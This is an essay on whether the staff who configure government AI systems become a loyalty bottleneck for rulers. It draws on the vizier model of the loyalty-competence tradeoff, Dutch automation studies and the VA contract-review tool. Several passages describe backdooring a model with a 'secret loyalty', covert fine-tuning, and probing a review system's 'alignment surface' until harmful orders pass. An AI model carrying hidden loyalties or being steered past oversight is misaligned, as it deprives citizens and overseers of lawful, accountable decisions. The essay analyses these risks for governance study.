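# Whether the engineers who configure government AI become a new loyalty bottleneck

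## The loyalty-competence tradeoff and the claim that it moves to the engineers

Anyone who governs through other people faces the loyalty-competence tradeoff. An able general can win a ruler's wars but can also overthrow him. Because abler subordinates may be more dangerous, rulers sometimes choose less able people who are more loyal. Here, "ruler" means whoever heads the executive, elected or not, and "loyalty" means readiness to do what the ruler wants, including what the law forbids or the subordinate thinks wrong. The term is not meant as praise. Most research on the tradeoff concerns dictatorships, where a ruler who loses office may also lose his life, but an elected president choosing a cabinet faces a milder form of it.

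Governments now use AI systems for some of the work of their officials. If the systems one day did most of it, a ruler would depend on far fewer people, but somebody would still have to train the systems, write their instructions and hold the passwords. The tradeoff would move to this much smaller group if the ruler could neither do without them nor safely trust them, as was true of the officials.

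### The dictator and his vizier

The political scientist Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, credits the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first formal model of the loyalty-competence tradeoff in autocracies. They published it in 2011 as "Dictators and Their Viziers".

The model has three players: a dictator, his vizier (chief minister), and an enemy who wants to take the dictator's place. The dictator doesn't know whether the enemy is strong enough to succeed. The vizier has a better idea, and the model defines his competence as how much better. The dictator employs him for this knowledge. The enemy then offers the vizier a bribe to change sides. If the enemy is strong, the betrayal succeeds and the vizier collects the bribe, but if the enemy is weak, the plot fails and the dictator can punish the vizier.

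Suppose, using invented numbers rather than Egorov and Sonin's, that the enemy is strong with probability 1/4. The vizier gains 1 by staying loyal. By betraying, he gains the bribe, *b*, if the enemy is strong and loses 3 if the enemy is weak.

A vizier who knows only these odds expects *b*/4 − (3/4 × 3) from betrayal, so the bribe has to reach 13 to match the 1 he gets by staying loyal. An equally greedy expert vizier who can see that the enemy is strong runs no risk of the penalty, so a bribe of 1, a thirteenth as much, is enough.

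Real advisers fall somewhere between knowing nothing and knowing everything. Suppose the vizier reads the enemy correctly in a certain share of cases, whether the enemy is strong or weak, and has just concluded that this one is strong:

| How often the vizier reads the enemy correctly | Chance that the enemy really is strong | Smallest bribe that works, penalty of 3 | Smallest bribe that works, penalty of 6 |
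|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure guessing) | 25% | 13 | 22 |
| 75% | 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 90% | 75% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Terror is a poor remedy, as the last column shows. Doubling the penalty raises the price of the vizier who guesses by 9 but doesn't change the price of the vizier who knows. A dictator must survive the treason to punish it, and the well-informed vizier commits treason only when he expects the dictator to fall. Rewards have the same weakness, since a deposed dictator can't pay them. If a loyal vizier could save the dictator from a strong enemy only half the time, and got nothing otherwise, the promised reward of 1 would be worth 1/2 to him and his price would fall accordingly.

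In this example, the dictator faces a tradeoff only against some enemies. An enemy who can pay more than 13 can buy either vizier, and one who can't pay even 1 can buy neither, so in both cases hiring the fool makes the dictator no safer. Against enemies in between, the fool does protect him, and the dictator has to weigh that protection against the loss of good advice. Egorov and Sonin conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators are the most likely to settle for mediocrity.

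In a 2013 Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two researchers, Egorov and Sonin, called their argument a "toy model", good for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise estimates. It deserves about that much weight. Their later paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, extended the argument over time. Repression lowers the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose later, so he puts even more weight on loyalty, and with less competent people around him he makes worse decisions.

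### Whether rulers really hire this way

Much of the evidence is anecdotal. Scharpf and Gläßel open *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* by quoting a Greek Military Police officer on recruitment: "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities." They also note that many members of the NKVD, Stalin's secret police, seem to have been poorly educated and less capable than other Soviet bureaucrats. But they warn that nobody had established whether underqualified people systematically dominated the NKVD or similar forces elsewhere.

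Argentina's Intelligence Battalion 601 ran the surveillance, detention and disappearance of thousands of people between 1975 and 1983. A study used the career records of all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975, 152 of whom served in the battalion, to compare each officer's class rank with his chance of ending up there. For an average infantry officer, the predicted chance was 2.5 percent if he finished at the top of his class and 9 percent, or 3.6 times as high, if he finished at the bottom. (The paper mistakenly calls this a 360 percent increase; it is 260 percent.) The difference is clear, though nine in ten officers from the very bottom of the class never joined.

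The cause of the difference is less clear. Scharpf and Gläßel explain it mostly by the officers' incentives. The army pushed out officers it didn't promote, so those with bad grades faced early retirement. They could rescue their careers by doing unpleasant work for the secret police, and the regime had reason to accept them because they had to be zealous to advance. This fits the idea that rulers trade ability for loyalty, but the study doesn't involve bribes or measure how well anyone could judge an enemy. Egorov and Sonin's argument about the vizier is a good one, but it has little direct evidence. Scharpf and Gläßel say that the parts of its mechanism are barely quantifiable and that nobody has tested them systematically.

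Other models produce the same tradeoff, and some of them look more like an engineer's situation. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) replaces private knowledge about enemies with subordinates' prospects under the next ruler. In the model, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, his loyalty affects the dictator's chance of survival, and the next ruler may hire him if the dictator falls. Less competent subordinates turn out to be more loyal. As Scharpf and Gläßel read the argument, able people do nothing when the ruler is in danger because they expect any successor to need them. Dictators who care about results therefore hire more competent people and lose power sooner. The same reasoning might apply to an engineer whose skills every government wants.

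In Gehlbach's model with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the subordinate himself may try to take the ruler's place, even if no outside enemy bribes him. Rulers therefore mostly pick moderately competent people. Gehlbach's example is Molotov, Stalin's right-hand man. A highly competent ruler can risk having a highly competent deputy, as Atatürk could. An incompetent ruler may do best with no deputy, which is how Idi Amin ran Uganda.

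McMahon and Slantchev dispute the claim that rulers want mediocrities. In a 2015 paper that Scharpf and Gläßel cite as the main dissent, they argue that a ruler always has an incentive to hire skilled guardians and should protect himself by limiting the resources he gives them. On their view, a ruler ends up with incompetent guardians only when he has mistaken them for competent ones.

### A workforce loyal to one person

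The tradeoff has new interest because AI might replace the people a leader depends on. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse, and that this dependence spreads power through society. They argue that AI systems more capable than human experts would make it feasible to replace these people with a workforce "singularly loyal" to one leader. In one of their scenarios, a popular president announces AI systems for the whole executive branch and demands that they put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. The president pushes ahead despite a media outcry and official resignations, and the courts, under pressure, allow it.

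The three authors do not think AI systems will behave this way by default. They expect pressure to make the systems follow the law and ethical norms, especially in government and the military, where many people will be watching. But they worry that leaders have both the motive and the authority to counter that pressure, that it is hard to specify what a system should do when the law is unclear or authorities disagree about it, and that a war or an emergency would reduce scrutiny. They also say the danger depends on AI much more advanced than what existed in April 2025, when they wrote.

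*AI can help fix America's quasi-deep state*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, recommends that Donald Trump use AI to shrink the federal workforce and to make sure the remaining bureaucracy is loyal to the president and his successors.

A president can demand that the systems put his directives first, but other people will have to make them do so. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Bakalar quotes a version of the idea in which the bureaucracy becomes loyal to "whomever has control of the models training or prompting", which for most rulers is somebody else.

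### What the engineers hold

Take an AI system that decides applications for housing benefit. Three things give a person power over it.

The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that the AI model receives before any user's request. It is written in ordinary language, so anyone who can open the file can read it. For example, it might include an instruction to send every application with an unverified address to the fraud team. Whoever changes that instruction changes how the system handles every such application from then on.

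*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. An engineer might train the model on ten thousand past decisions so that it learns to decide the same way. This changes the numbers inside the model without adding any text that a reader could inspect. If the chosen decisions were harsh towards one district, the model may become harsh towards it too, even if its instructions contain nothing about that district.

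A *credential* is a password, key or account right that lets its holder read, change or stop the system. Even a brilliant engineer needs one to access the benefit system, and a clerk with the right one can switch the system off without any technical skill.

"Configuration" covers an AI system's instructions, its further training, the data sources it consults, its tools and permissions, and the logs it keeps. The configuration staff are the people who write, change or approve the configuration, or who hold the credentials needed to change it. "Engineers" is shorthand for these staff, although some may be managers or contractors.

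### The claim, premise by premise

With these terms the claim can take a stricter form:

1. AI systems replace many of the officials on whom a ruler depends.
2. The configuration sets how those systems behave.
3. Few people control the configuration.
4. Those people need rare skill.
5. The ruler cannot judge their work.
6. So the loyalty-competence tradeoff returns among them.

The first premise is a forecast, and governments have only begun to make it true. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, another opinion piece, the US government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch as of 13 April 2026, with 1,818 of them in operation or in pilot. A use of AI doesn't necessarily replace an official, since the tool may only draft his letters. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*,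 expect much more from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They treat automating officials' discretion as one of the main ways AGI could upset the balance between the state and individual liberty.

On the second premise, Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI and Civil Service Purges*, give the plainest account of what would change. New presidents' orders often have no real effect until they change what civil servants do, and the large number of civil servants, many of whom outlast several presidents, helps keep government stable. Automation would remove this stabilising influence as discretion moves from officials to the designers of the systems. An automated welfare programme could start to favour one group over another "with a single prompt change". Schneier and Sanders are thinking of a president ordering the change,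 but the person who types it could type something else. That person might even train the system to have a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent principal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* treats this as a particularly acute concern in government.

The word "few" in the third premise is vaguer than it looks, partly because the people who configure the AI need not all work for the government. Schneier and Sanders point out that a small number of companies decide how the most widely used models work, what data they learn from and which instructions they follow. A ruler who buys such a model depends on people he did not hire and may never meet.

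The fourth premise is probably true of only some of the work. Writing a good system prompt takes practice, but any literate official can write a crude one, which may be enough for sabotage. It is harder to fine-tune a large model so that it reliably does what its owner wants, even in cases nobody tested. Using a credential, as noted, requires no skill. The claim is strongest where one person has both the rare skill and the credential, because an expert without the credential needs an accomplice.

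Argentina is a useful contrast for the fifth premise. Scharpf and Gläßel assume that a regime can observe an officer's competence, because the academy ranked him, but not his loyalty. A ruler with no technical training may be unable to observe either in an engineer. If the benefit system starts refusing the wrong people, the ruler may not know whether the cause is a mistake or a betrayal, and so whether he needs a better engineer or a more loyal one. He can hire advisers to tell him, but he then has to trust them.

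If all five premises hold, a small group matters a great deal to the ruler. The group may then be a *loyalty bottleneck*, meaning that its disloyalty or refusal would be enough to defeat the ruler's control of the whole system. A tradeoff between loyalty and competence also requires that the better engineers be the more dangerous ones, which the five premises don't establish.

Egorov and Sonin's result can't simply fill this gap, because it depends on a different skill. Their vizier is dangerous because he can judge a plot's odds, and knowing how to fine-tune a model doesn't make a person good at that. A first-rate engineer may have no idea whether a coup will succeed. If an enemy asks him to join one, he is in the position of the vizier who guesses, who wants 13 in the example above.

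An engineer is dangerous because he may be able to change the system without anyone noticing. To include this in the same calculation, suppose betrayal is worth *b* if the change stays hidden and −3 if somebody finds it, with loyalty still worth 1. An engineer who puts the chance of discovery at 3/4 then needs a bribe of 13, while one who is certain he can hide his work needs only 1. So a tradeoff could return if the engineers who are best at making the system work are also best at hiding changes to it.

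A vizier's knowledge of the enemy makes him both useful and dangerous, so the dictator cannot remove the danger without losing the advice. An engineer's usefulness is easier to separate from his ability to hide a change. If a ruler has a second engineer read every change, the first may become harder to buy off without the ruler having to hire anyone less competent, provided the second engineer is honest and able to spot a hidden change.

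The engineer also faces a risk of punishment that the informed vizier escapes by acting only when the dictator is about to fall. If an engineer quietly diverts benefit payments to his home town and somebody finds the change a year later, the ruler is still in office to punish him. The engineer would escape punishment as the vizier does only if the sabotage itself ended the ruler's hold on power, such as switching off the systems that guard the palace on the night of a coup.

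## How automation moves discretion from officials to system designers

Governments began giving officials' work to computers in the 1960s, so there is already some evidence on whether machines can replace the people a ruler depends on, and whether the people who set up the machines then decide what the machines do.

Kenneth Culp Davis defined *discretion* in 1969 as a public officer's freedom to choose among possible courses of action and inaction, within the limits of his authority. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) starts from this definition. An official has discretion, for example, if the law denies housing benefit to people with "adequate savings" and nobody has told her what "adequate" means. The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term *street-level bureaucrats* for officials who make such choices while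 dealing directly with the public, and argued in 1980 that their choices effectively become the government's policy.

A ruler may dislike this freedom, since an official who interprets an order can also weaken it. But he can't simply abolish it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out that strict rules would stop officials from adapting decisions to complex or novel situations.

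### The Dutch student-grant office

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Dutch agency for student grants lost almost all its street-level bureaucrats. Originally, its officials decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and how much money to give. If the parents were shopkeepers without proper accounts, the official estimated their income. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Superiors had to sign the decisions, but little else restrained the officials.

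The first computers arrived in the mid-1960s and only stored records and printed decisions. To print decisions from a template, the office needed a fixed list of possible decisions. To choose from the list, it needed a standard method of assessment, and that method determined what information to collect. Each automated step therefore forced the office to standardise the step before it. Growing numbers of applicants added to the pressure to standardise. By the early 1980s, the computer proposed a decision and the official, who was still formally responsible, pressed a button to accept it.

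In 1986, a new law set out the assessment in detail, and a new agency replaced the officials with clerks who typed in students' forms. The computer decided each application and printed the letter. A person assessed the application only if the student objected. After another reorganisation around 1996, the typing began to disappear because students entered their own data and the agency linked its computers to tax and municipal records. The remaining staff built and maintained the system, apart from managers, help-desk workers and the lawyers who handled objections.

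Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three kinds of bureaucracy, and the grant office passed through all of them:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work the computer does | Keeps records | Assesses cases that staff type in | Runs the whole process |
| Who handles an ordinary case | An official who judges it | A clerk at a screen | Nobody |
| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
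| Student grants | Until the mid-1960s | Formally from 1986 | Emerging from about 1996 |

Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a driver who still refused to pay could end up before a judge. Under the new system, a camera photographs the number plate and a computer at a central agency sends a fixed fine. Nobody with discretion looks at the case unless the driver appeals. Bovens and Zouridis report that the prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine even if the driver could prove that a road sign was missing.

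So governments were able to replace many officials long before modern AI, at least in some kinds of work. Both agencies made huge numbers of similar decisions under laws that amounted to "if this, then that". Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to such "decision-making factories" and leave open whether it applies to teaching, nursing or policing. The limit matters because the people a ruler has most reason to fear, such as generals and police chiefs, don't do this kind of work.

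### Who holds the discretion now

Bovens and Zouridis say the new holders of discretion are the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. They turn laws into software, and laws are rarely precise enough to dictate every choice. For example, the student-finance law covered travel expenses, and the designers had to turn that provision into a formula, which an administrative court later rejected. A mistaken formula applied to every student, whereas an official who misread the old rules could harm only the students whose files he handled.

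The safeguards Bovens and Zouridis propose are mostly ways to check what the designers have written. Before adopting a new law, parliament would review how it will work as software, and the audit office or a separate supervisor might inspect the systems afterwards. Agencies would publish their decision trees and checklists online. For people whose circumstances the software doesn't fit, they suggest hardship clauses, which would allow requests for an exception, and citizen panels, which would point out unjust results.

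In *Automated Discretion* (2020), Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens returned to the subject and found that automation had gone further. Computers decided 77 percent of Dutch child-benefit cases in 2014 and about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns people submitted each year. But the earlier account, in which a few designers at the centre of one agency held the discretion, needed revising.

Agencies had linked their systems into chains, so that a birth registration prompted an automatic application for child benefit, and the result could prompt another agency's computers to prepare a supplement. Data analysts had also begun to influence which cases an agency investigated, by looking for patterns in the records such as signs of tax fraud. After some expensive failures with large IT projects, software teams had switched to making many small changes. The traffic-fine agency housed a group of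 developers in a separate building nearby and left them free to think up improvements.

Zouridis and colleagues conclude that the engineers' discretion seems to have grown since 2000. It had also spread among more people in more organisations, so it was less clear that only a few people held it. Formally, a minister or senior manager still had to approve each new application or link, but that approval may be a weak check. In both the child-benefit and the tax systems, staff had patched old software for so many years that even IT experts couldn't separate the decision rules from the rest of the software. A manager who approves a change to such a system largely has to trust the developer's account of it, and the developer may not fully understand it either.

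### What front-line staff keep

Not everyone accepts that computers take discretion away from front-line workers. Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, calls this view the "curtailment thesis" and contrasts it with the "enablement thesis", which holds that technology gives these workers new resources.

A 2007 study of Dutch subsidy allocation by Jorna and Wagenaar challenges the curtailment thesis. As Zouridis and colleagues acknowledge, it found that staff still had room to interpret and choose. The computers had hidden this discretion rather than moved it. According to Goldsmith and Yang, the system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion had gone into them. A caseworker might think hard about whether a lodger belongs to a household, then enter a one-digit code that makes the decision look routine in the records.

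Goldsmith and Yang also collect cases where officials still used their own judgement alongside newer tools. In Valencia, an algorithm flags possible irregularities in public purchasing, but civil servants decide what the alerts mean. Danish caseworkers can reject software suggestions for unemployed people. In two Swedish municipalities, software proposes decisions on social assistance, and caseworkers settle the ones where the data conflict or the client's situation is unusual. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found that front-line workers only partly used a digital tool because they preferred to deal with clients in the traditional way.

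These accounts mostly describe different tasks. Software can calculate a child benefit that depends on the child's age, but someone may have to talk to an unemployed man to find out why he keeps missing interviews. The same agency can do both kinds of work. The Dutch child-benefit office left 23 percent of its cases to civil servants, either because the system had marked the cases as possible fraud or because they had a foreign element and incomplete data.

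Designers have some influence even over the cases that officials still decide. They choose which cases the software passes on, so an official who would have made an exception for a family may never see its application. They also affect what she sees when a case reaches her. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that an official can keep the right to sign a decision while the real judgement moves to whatever selects the evidence and drafts the text. This doesn't always happen. Judges in Pennsylvania often disregarded AI-generated risk scores because they didn't understand how the tool worked, according to research that Goldsmith and Yang cite.

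Partial automation may be worse for the ruler than either full automation or none. Front-line staff can still obstruct him in the cases that need judgement, and he also has to worry about the designers.

### When a language model replaces fixed rules

The Dutch systems applied fixed rules, so a designer who understood a rule could predict its result in every case. A large language model, which is trained on text to read and write ordinary language, is less predictable. Suppose the designer of a housing-benefit system tells the model to send applications that "look dishonest" to the fraud team. The model has to interpret "dishonest" each time and may treat two similar applications differently. The designer can make referrals more or less common by rewording the instruction, but she can't be sure whether a particular applicant will be referred.

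She has looser control than the designers of the student-grant software, but over more kinds of work. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports an older contrast between officials, who can reflect on a novel case as they decide it, and algorithms, which make illogical decisions about such cases and can improve only later, with new data. A language model narrows this gap because it can read a tenant's letter about why he missed a deadline and respond to a reason no designer foresaw, though it may judge that reason badly. Automation could therefore spread to some of the tasks in which front-line staff still have discretion.

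Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, worry that if one model handles every case, its disposition will replace the different moral outlooks of government officials. Because their outlooks differ, officials correct one another, and some question instructions or blow the whistle.

Agencies also have to defend their decisions in court, which is hard when a model's outputs are uncertain. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) argues that agencies will therefore add thresholds, exception rules and records around the model. In the housing example, the model might score each application for signs of fraud. The agency could approve those below 40, refer those above 80 to the fraud team and have an official read the rest. The designers can decide what happens at each score, even though they can't dictate the score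 itself.

The agency needs enough staff to read the applications in the middle. If it receives a million applications a year and a tenth score between 40 and 80, officials have to read 100,000. If cuts leave only enough staff for 50,000, the agency must narrow the middle band or use the system for fewer cases. Peterson's model includes this constraint, so the more work an agency gives to AI, the less of it humans can review.

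Signs of this pressure have appeared in the United States. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and then report back. He would give them minimal privileges and let them run without a person only on a well-protected network with continuous monitoring. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop.

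Rojas is one official, and he was talking about AI tools in general, not decisions about farm payments. Still, he said only that his department could no longer afford human checks, not that they had become unnecessary. If monitoring replaces the review of individual decisions, most of the people still watching the system may be IT staff.

### What a new government inherits

A government's AI systems can remain in use after it loses office. Peterson imagines a new leader who wants to turn a regulator against his opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional bureaucracy, he would need many officials to interpret the rules selectively. If his predecessors have built an AI review process, he inherits a tool that is more obedient than those officials and can handle large numbers of cases and write plausible justifications for its decisions.

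Peterson uses the term *alignment surface* for the boundary between what passes such a review and what gets flagged. The boundary is meant to keep the government within the law, but if it is stable, insiders can learn where it lies. When the system flags a draft order, the new leader's staff can reword it and try again.

In the model, the chance that at least one harmful measure succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*M* × *N*). Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt passes review and lasts long enough to do damage, *M* is the number of attempts the leader can make at each decision point, and *N* is the number of decision points. With invented values of 1 percent for *p*, 20 attempts and 10 decision points, the leader has about an 87 percent chance of success. If access controls limit him to 2 attempts at each point, the chance falls to 18 percent.

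The formula treats the attempts as independent, but Peterson notes that the danger could be greater because agencies often share tools, so a trick that works in one may work in another. More standardised reviews also raise *p*, since the leader learns more from each refusal. Better records deter open lawbreaking at first, but in the model this benefit shrinks as standardisation increases, and past some point further standardisation can do more harm than good. The paper doesn't test this theory on data from real governments.

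If Peterson is right, a ruler sometimes doesn't need the designers' loyalty. The ruler in his example exploits the system by changing what he submits, not how it is configured. He can do this even if the designers dislike him, provided they keep the system running and don't tighten the review.

He does need them if he wants something that no rewording will get past the review, or if his predecessors' designers built in a tendency that he wants to remove. Replacing the whole system would be expensive. Peterson expects even well-meaning governments to repair only part of what they inherit, because the cost of further repairs eventually exceeds the benefit. With software as old as the Dutch child-benefit system, a new minister might struggle to find anyone who knows exactly which rules it applies.

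## What the people who configure a government's AI can change

The third premise, that few people control the configuration, is hard to test as stated because different people usually control different parts. The company that trained a model may never see an agency's instructions to it, and the administrator who hands out accounts may not know how to write those instructions. A handful of people could control one part while hundreds share control of another.

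### The parts of a configuration

The *base model* is the AI model as its vendor delivers it. The table shows who usually holds the base model and each of the other parts of a configuration, though this varies by agency.

| Part | Who usually holds it | What a change can do | How soon it takes effect | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The vendor; the agency chooses which model to use | Alter how the system handles every kind of request | When the vendor or agency switches versions | Testers, or users if the answers change visibly |
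| Fine-tuning | Vendor, contractor or specialist engineers | Shift decisions without leaving any readable instruction | After a training run, so hours to weeks | Someone who tests the model's decisions |
| System prompt | Agency engineer or administrator | Redirect every case of a given kind | From the next conversation | Anyone who can read the file |
| Data | Whoever maintains the documents or records | Remove a rule or a fact from the answers | From the next search | Someone who knows the missing document |
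| Tools and permissions | Administrator, or the owner of the other system | Let the model act, for example by sending emails or payments | At once | The owner of the other system |
| Credentials | Administrators who manage accounts | Let one person in or lock everyone out | At once | Anyone locked out, and security staff |
| Logs | Administrators and security staff | Hide who changed what | At once | An auditor who finds a gap |

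Agencies tend to pick their base model from a short list. The General Services Administration (GSA), which supplies other federal agencies with buildings and technology, runs USAi, a shared platform with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. GovCIO Media reported in *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce* that officials expect GSA to act as a "curator of sorts" and decide which models agencies can test. GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the department has since added versions of Grok and ChatGPT.

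The vendor's staff decide much of a model's behaviour before any official uses it. OpenAI, for example, builds safety controls into the custom ChatGPT it supplies to GenAI.mil. An agency that dislikes a model can replace it, but this takes time. After President Trump banned Anthropic's models across the government, agencies had six months to phase them out. The Energy Department's own AI tools ran only on Gemini, and the ban prompted it to look for other vendors so that it wouldn't be stuck with one, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills*.

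Vendors have less freedom to fine-tune models on what officials type. OpenAI doesn't train its models on Treasury data, according to the Department of the Treasury's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026). GSA's privacy assessment of its own use of USAi (2026) lists a similar ban among the agency's contractual restrictions on model providers. These bans don't stop a vendor from retraining the model on other data.

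Changing the system prompt may take the fewest people. GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* credits the platform's chat tool to one product manager and one engineer, both on fellowships, who worked with designers, evaluators and the platform's other engineers. The team's work included system prompts. In *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, Salvaggio (2025) worried, as Schneier and Sanders did, that leaders could redirect an agency by changing its system prompts once its employees were gone.

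Whoever maintains the data can influence answers without touching the model or its instructions. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, has been moving its search tool for defence policies into GenAI.mil. If somebody left the current travel rules out of the collection, the model might answer from the old ones, and a soldier could lose money by following them. The person responsible might be a records clerk, not an engineer. An agency can also give a model access to far more data with one setting, such as web search. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, examined two of the department's chat tools. Neither could search the web during the review, but the department later reported that one of them could.

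Permissions limit the harm a bad instruction can do. In DefenseScoop, one GenAI.mil user described an AI agent that could write a news brief every morning but couldn't email it to anyone, including the person who had set it up, or reach the department's internal files. An administrator who lifted those limits would make the agent more useful, but a malicious instruction could then cause it to send internal files to an outsider.

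According to GSA, a supervisor assigns each ordinary user's role on USAi. Administrators who manage accounts and configuration settings need management's approval, and GSA reviews their access. GSA logs what administrators do but keeps raw prompts and responses for only 30 days. If an administrator changed a system prompt on 1 March and restored it on 5 March, an investigator who began in mid-April might find a record of the change but not the raw conversations it affected. The Department of the Treasury also deletes ChatGPT chats after 30 days, but it sends prompts and conversations to its security operations centre, where an administrator of the chat tool may be unable to erase them.

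Logs help less if nobody can connect them to the system's effects. The VA Office of Inspector General found that the VA couldn't tell which medical records its staff had written with AI. The auditors also searched a patient-safety database that receives about 180,000 reports a year and found no mention of AI. They didn't conclude that AI had caused no harm, because staff might classify an incident by what happened to the patient and leave out the AI.

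### Who decides, writes, approves and holds the keys

"The engineers" covers four roles. For example, a housing minister might decide that people who own a second home should no longer receive benefit, an engineer then writes this into the system prompt, a reviewer approves the wording, and an administrator with the right credential installs it.

Each of them can frustrate the ruler in a different way. The minister can choose a policy the ruler doesn't want. The engineer can write a loophole, perhaps by exempting company-owned second homes. The reviewer can hold up a good change or let a bad one through. The administrator can refuse to install the new prompt or can shut the system down.

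If one person writes, approves and installs the prompt, the minister depends completely on that person. Dividing the work among three people helps more if a plot would need all three than if one of them could carry it out alone.

Sometimes nobody is responsible for approving an AI tool. The VA Office of Inspector General found that the VA's health offices and field staff could develop or buy AI without formal approval. The department required testing, monitoring and human oversight for a tool that listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes, because it classified the tool as high-impact. It didn't classify its general chat tools that way, even though staff used them for similar notes. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, and one said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". So an official who decides how to classify a tool may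 also decide whether anyone checks it.

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025, Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had about 76,000. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran, sent the VA Sahil Lavingia, who started on 17 March. He had nearly 15 years' experience as a software engineer and entrepreneur, but ProPublica reported that he had no formal training in AI and had never worked in government or health care. He finished the first version of a contract-review tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code.

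The tool ran each contract through an OpenAI model twice, each time giving it only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. The first pass extracted facts such as the vendor's name and the contract's value. The second determined whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for a contract the VA could cancel. According to ProPublica, the character limit puzzled experts because OpenAI had models that could process over 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. So he could write the instructions, but he had little choice of base model.

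He later published the prompts. The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, quotes them at length. Many of the instructions contained a judgement about how the VA should work:

| What Lavingia told the model | The judgement it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep direct patient care, and cancel work several layers removed from it | Which support services a hospital can do without | The model flagged internet service for VA offices |
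| Cancel work that employees could easily take over | Whether the VA had enough employees | The model flagged more than 500 contracts on this ground, during a hiring freeze |
| Cancel diversity programmes | What counts as one | The model flagged very few, perhaps because the opening pages rarely mention them |
| Keep audits and compliance reviews | Whether a contract is for a review or for ordinary administration | The model still flagged many as "soft services" |
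| Flag maintenance that seems too expensive | What a fair price is | A procurement expert saw no way for the model to know |

Trump wanted spending cuts and an end to diversity programmes, and Lavingia's prompt reflected both aims. But the president hadn't told anyone whether a hospital needs an outside firm to manage its medical equipment, and the prompt listed that work for cancellation. It also listed support for initiatives such as the PACT Act, a 2022 law that expanded care for veterans exposed to toxic substances. It isn't clear whether anyone above Lavingia asked for that line.

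Other DOGE staff did influence the prompt's wording. Lavingia, who wrote it, labelled one passage as clarifications based on past errors, and all three of its instructions made the model flag more contracts. He told ProPublica that a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. The passage's numbering starts at 2, and Lavingia guessed that he had left out a point he disagreed with, which would mean he overruled a colleague by omitting a line.

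The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model had found none of the information it was searching for, but it treated the contract as administrative support and flagged it anyway.

These look like mistakes made in a hurry, but a disloyal engineer could have used the same prompt to protect a friend's company. Lavingia listed 17 kinds of audit, inspection and review that the model should spare, and an eighteenth that covered the company's work might not have looked out of place. This protection would have been unreliable, though, because the model often failed to apply the other 17 exemptions.

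The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia said he gave VA employees a list with those contracts at the top, and that the department cancelled nothing without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA's press secretary also said that contracting experts and senior staff had reviewed the decisions.

Both men had reason to stress the review, because the review made Lavingia less responsible for the cancellations and the VA less dependent on a faulty tool. VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, one employee had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited such defences to 255 characters.

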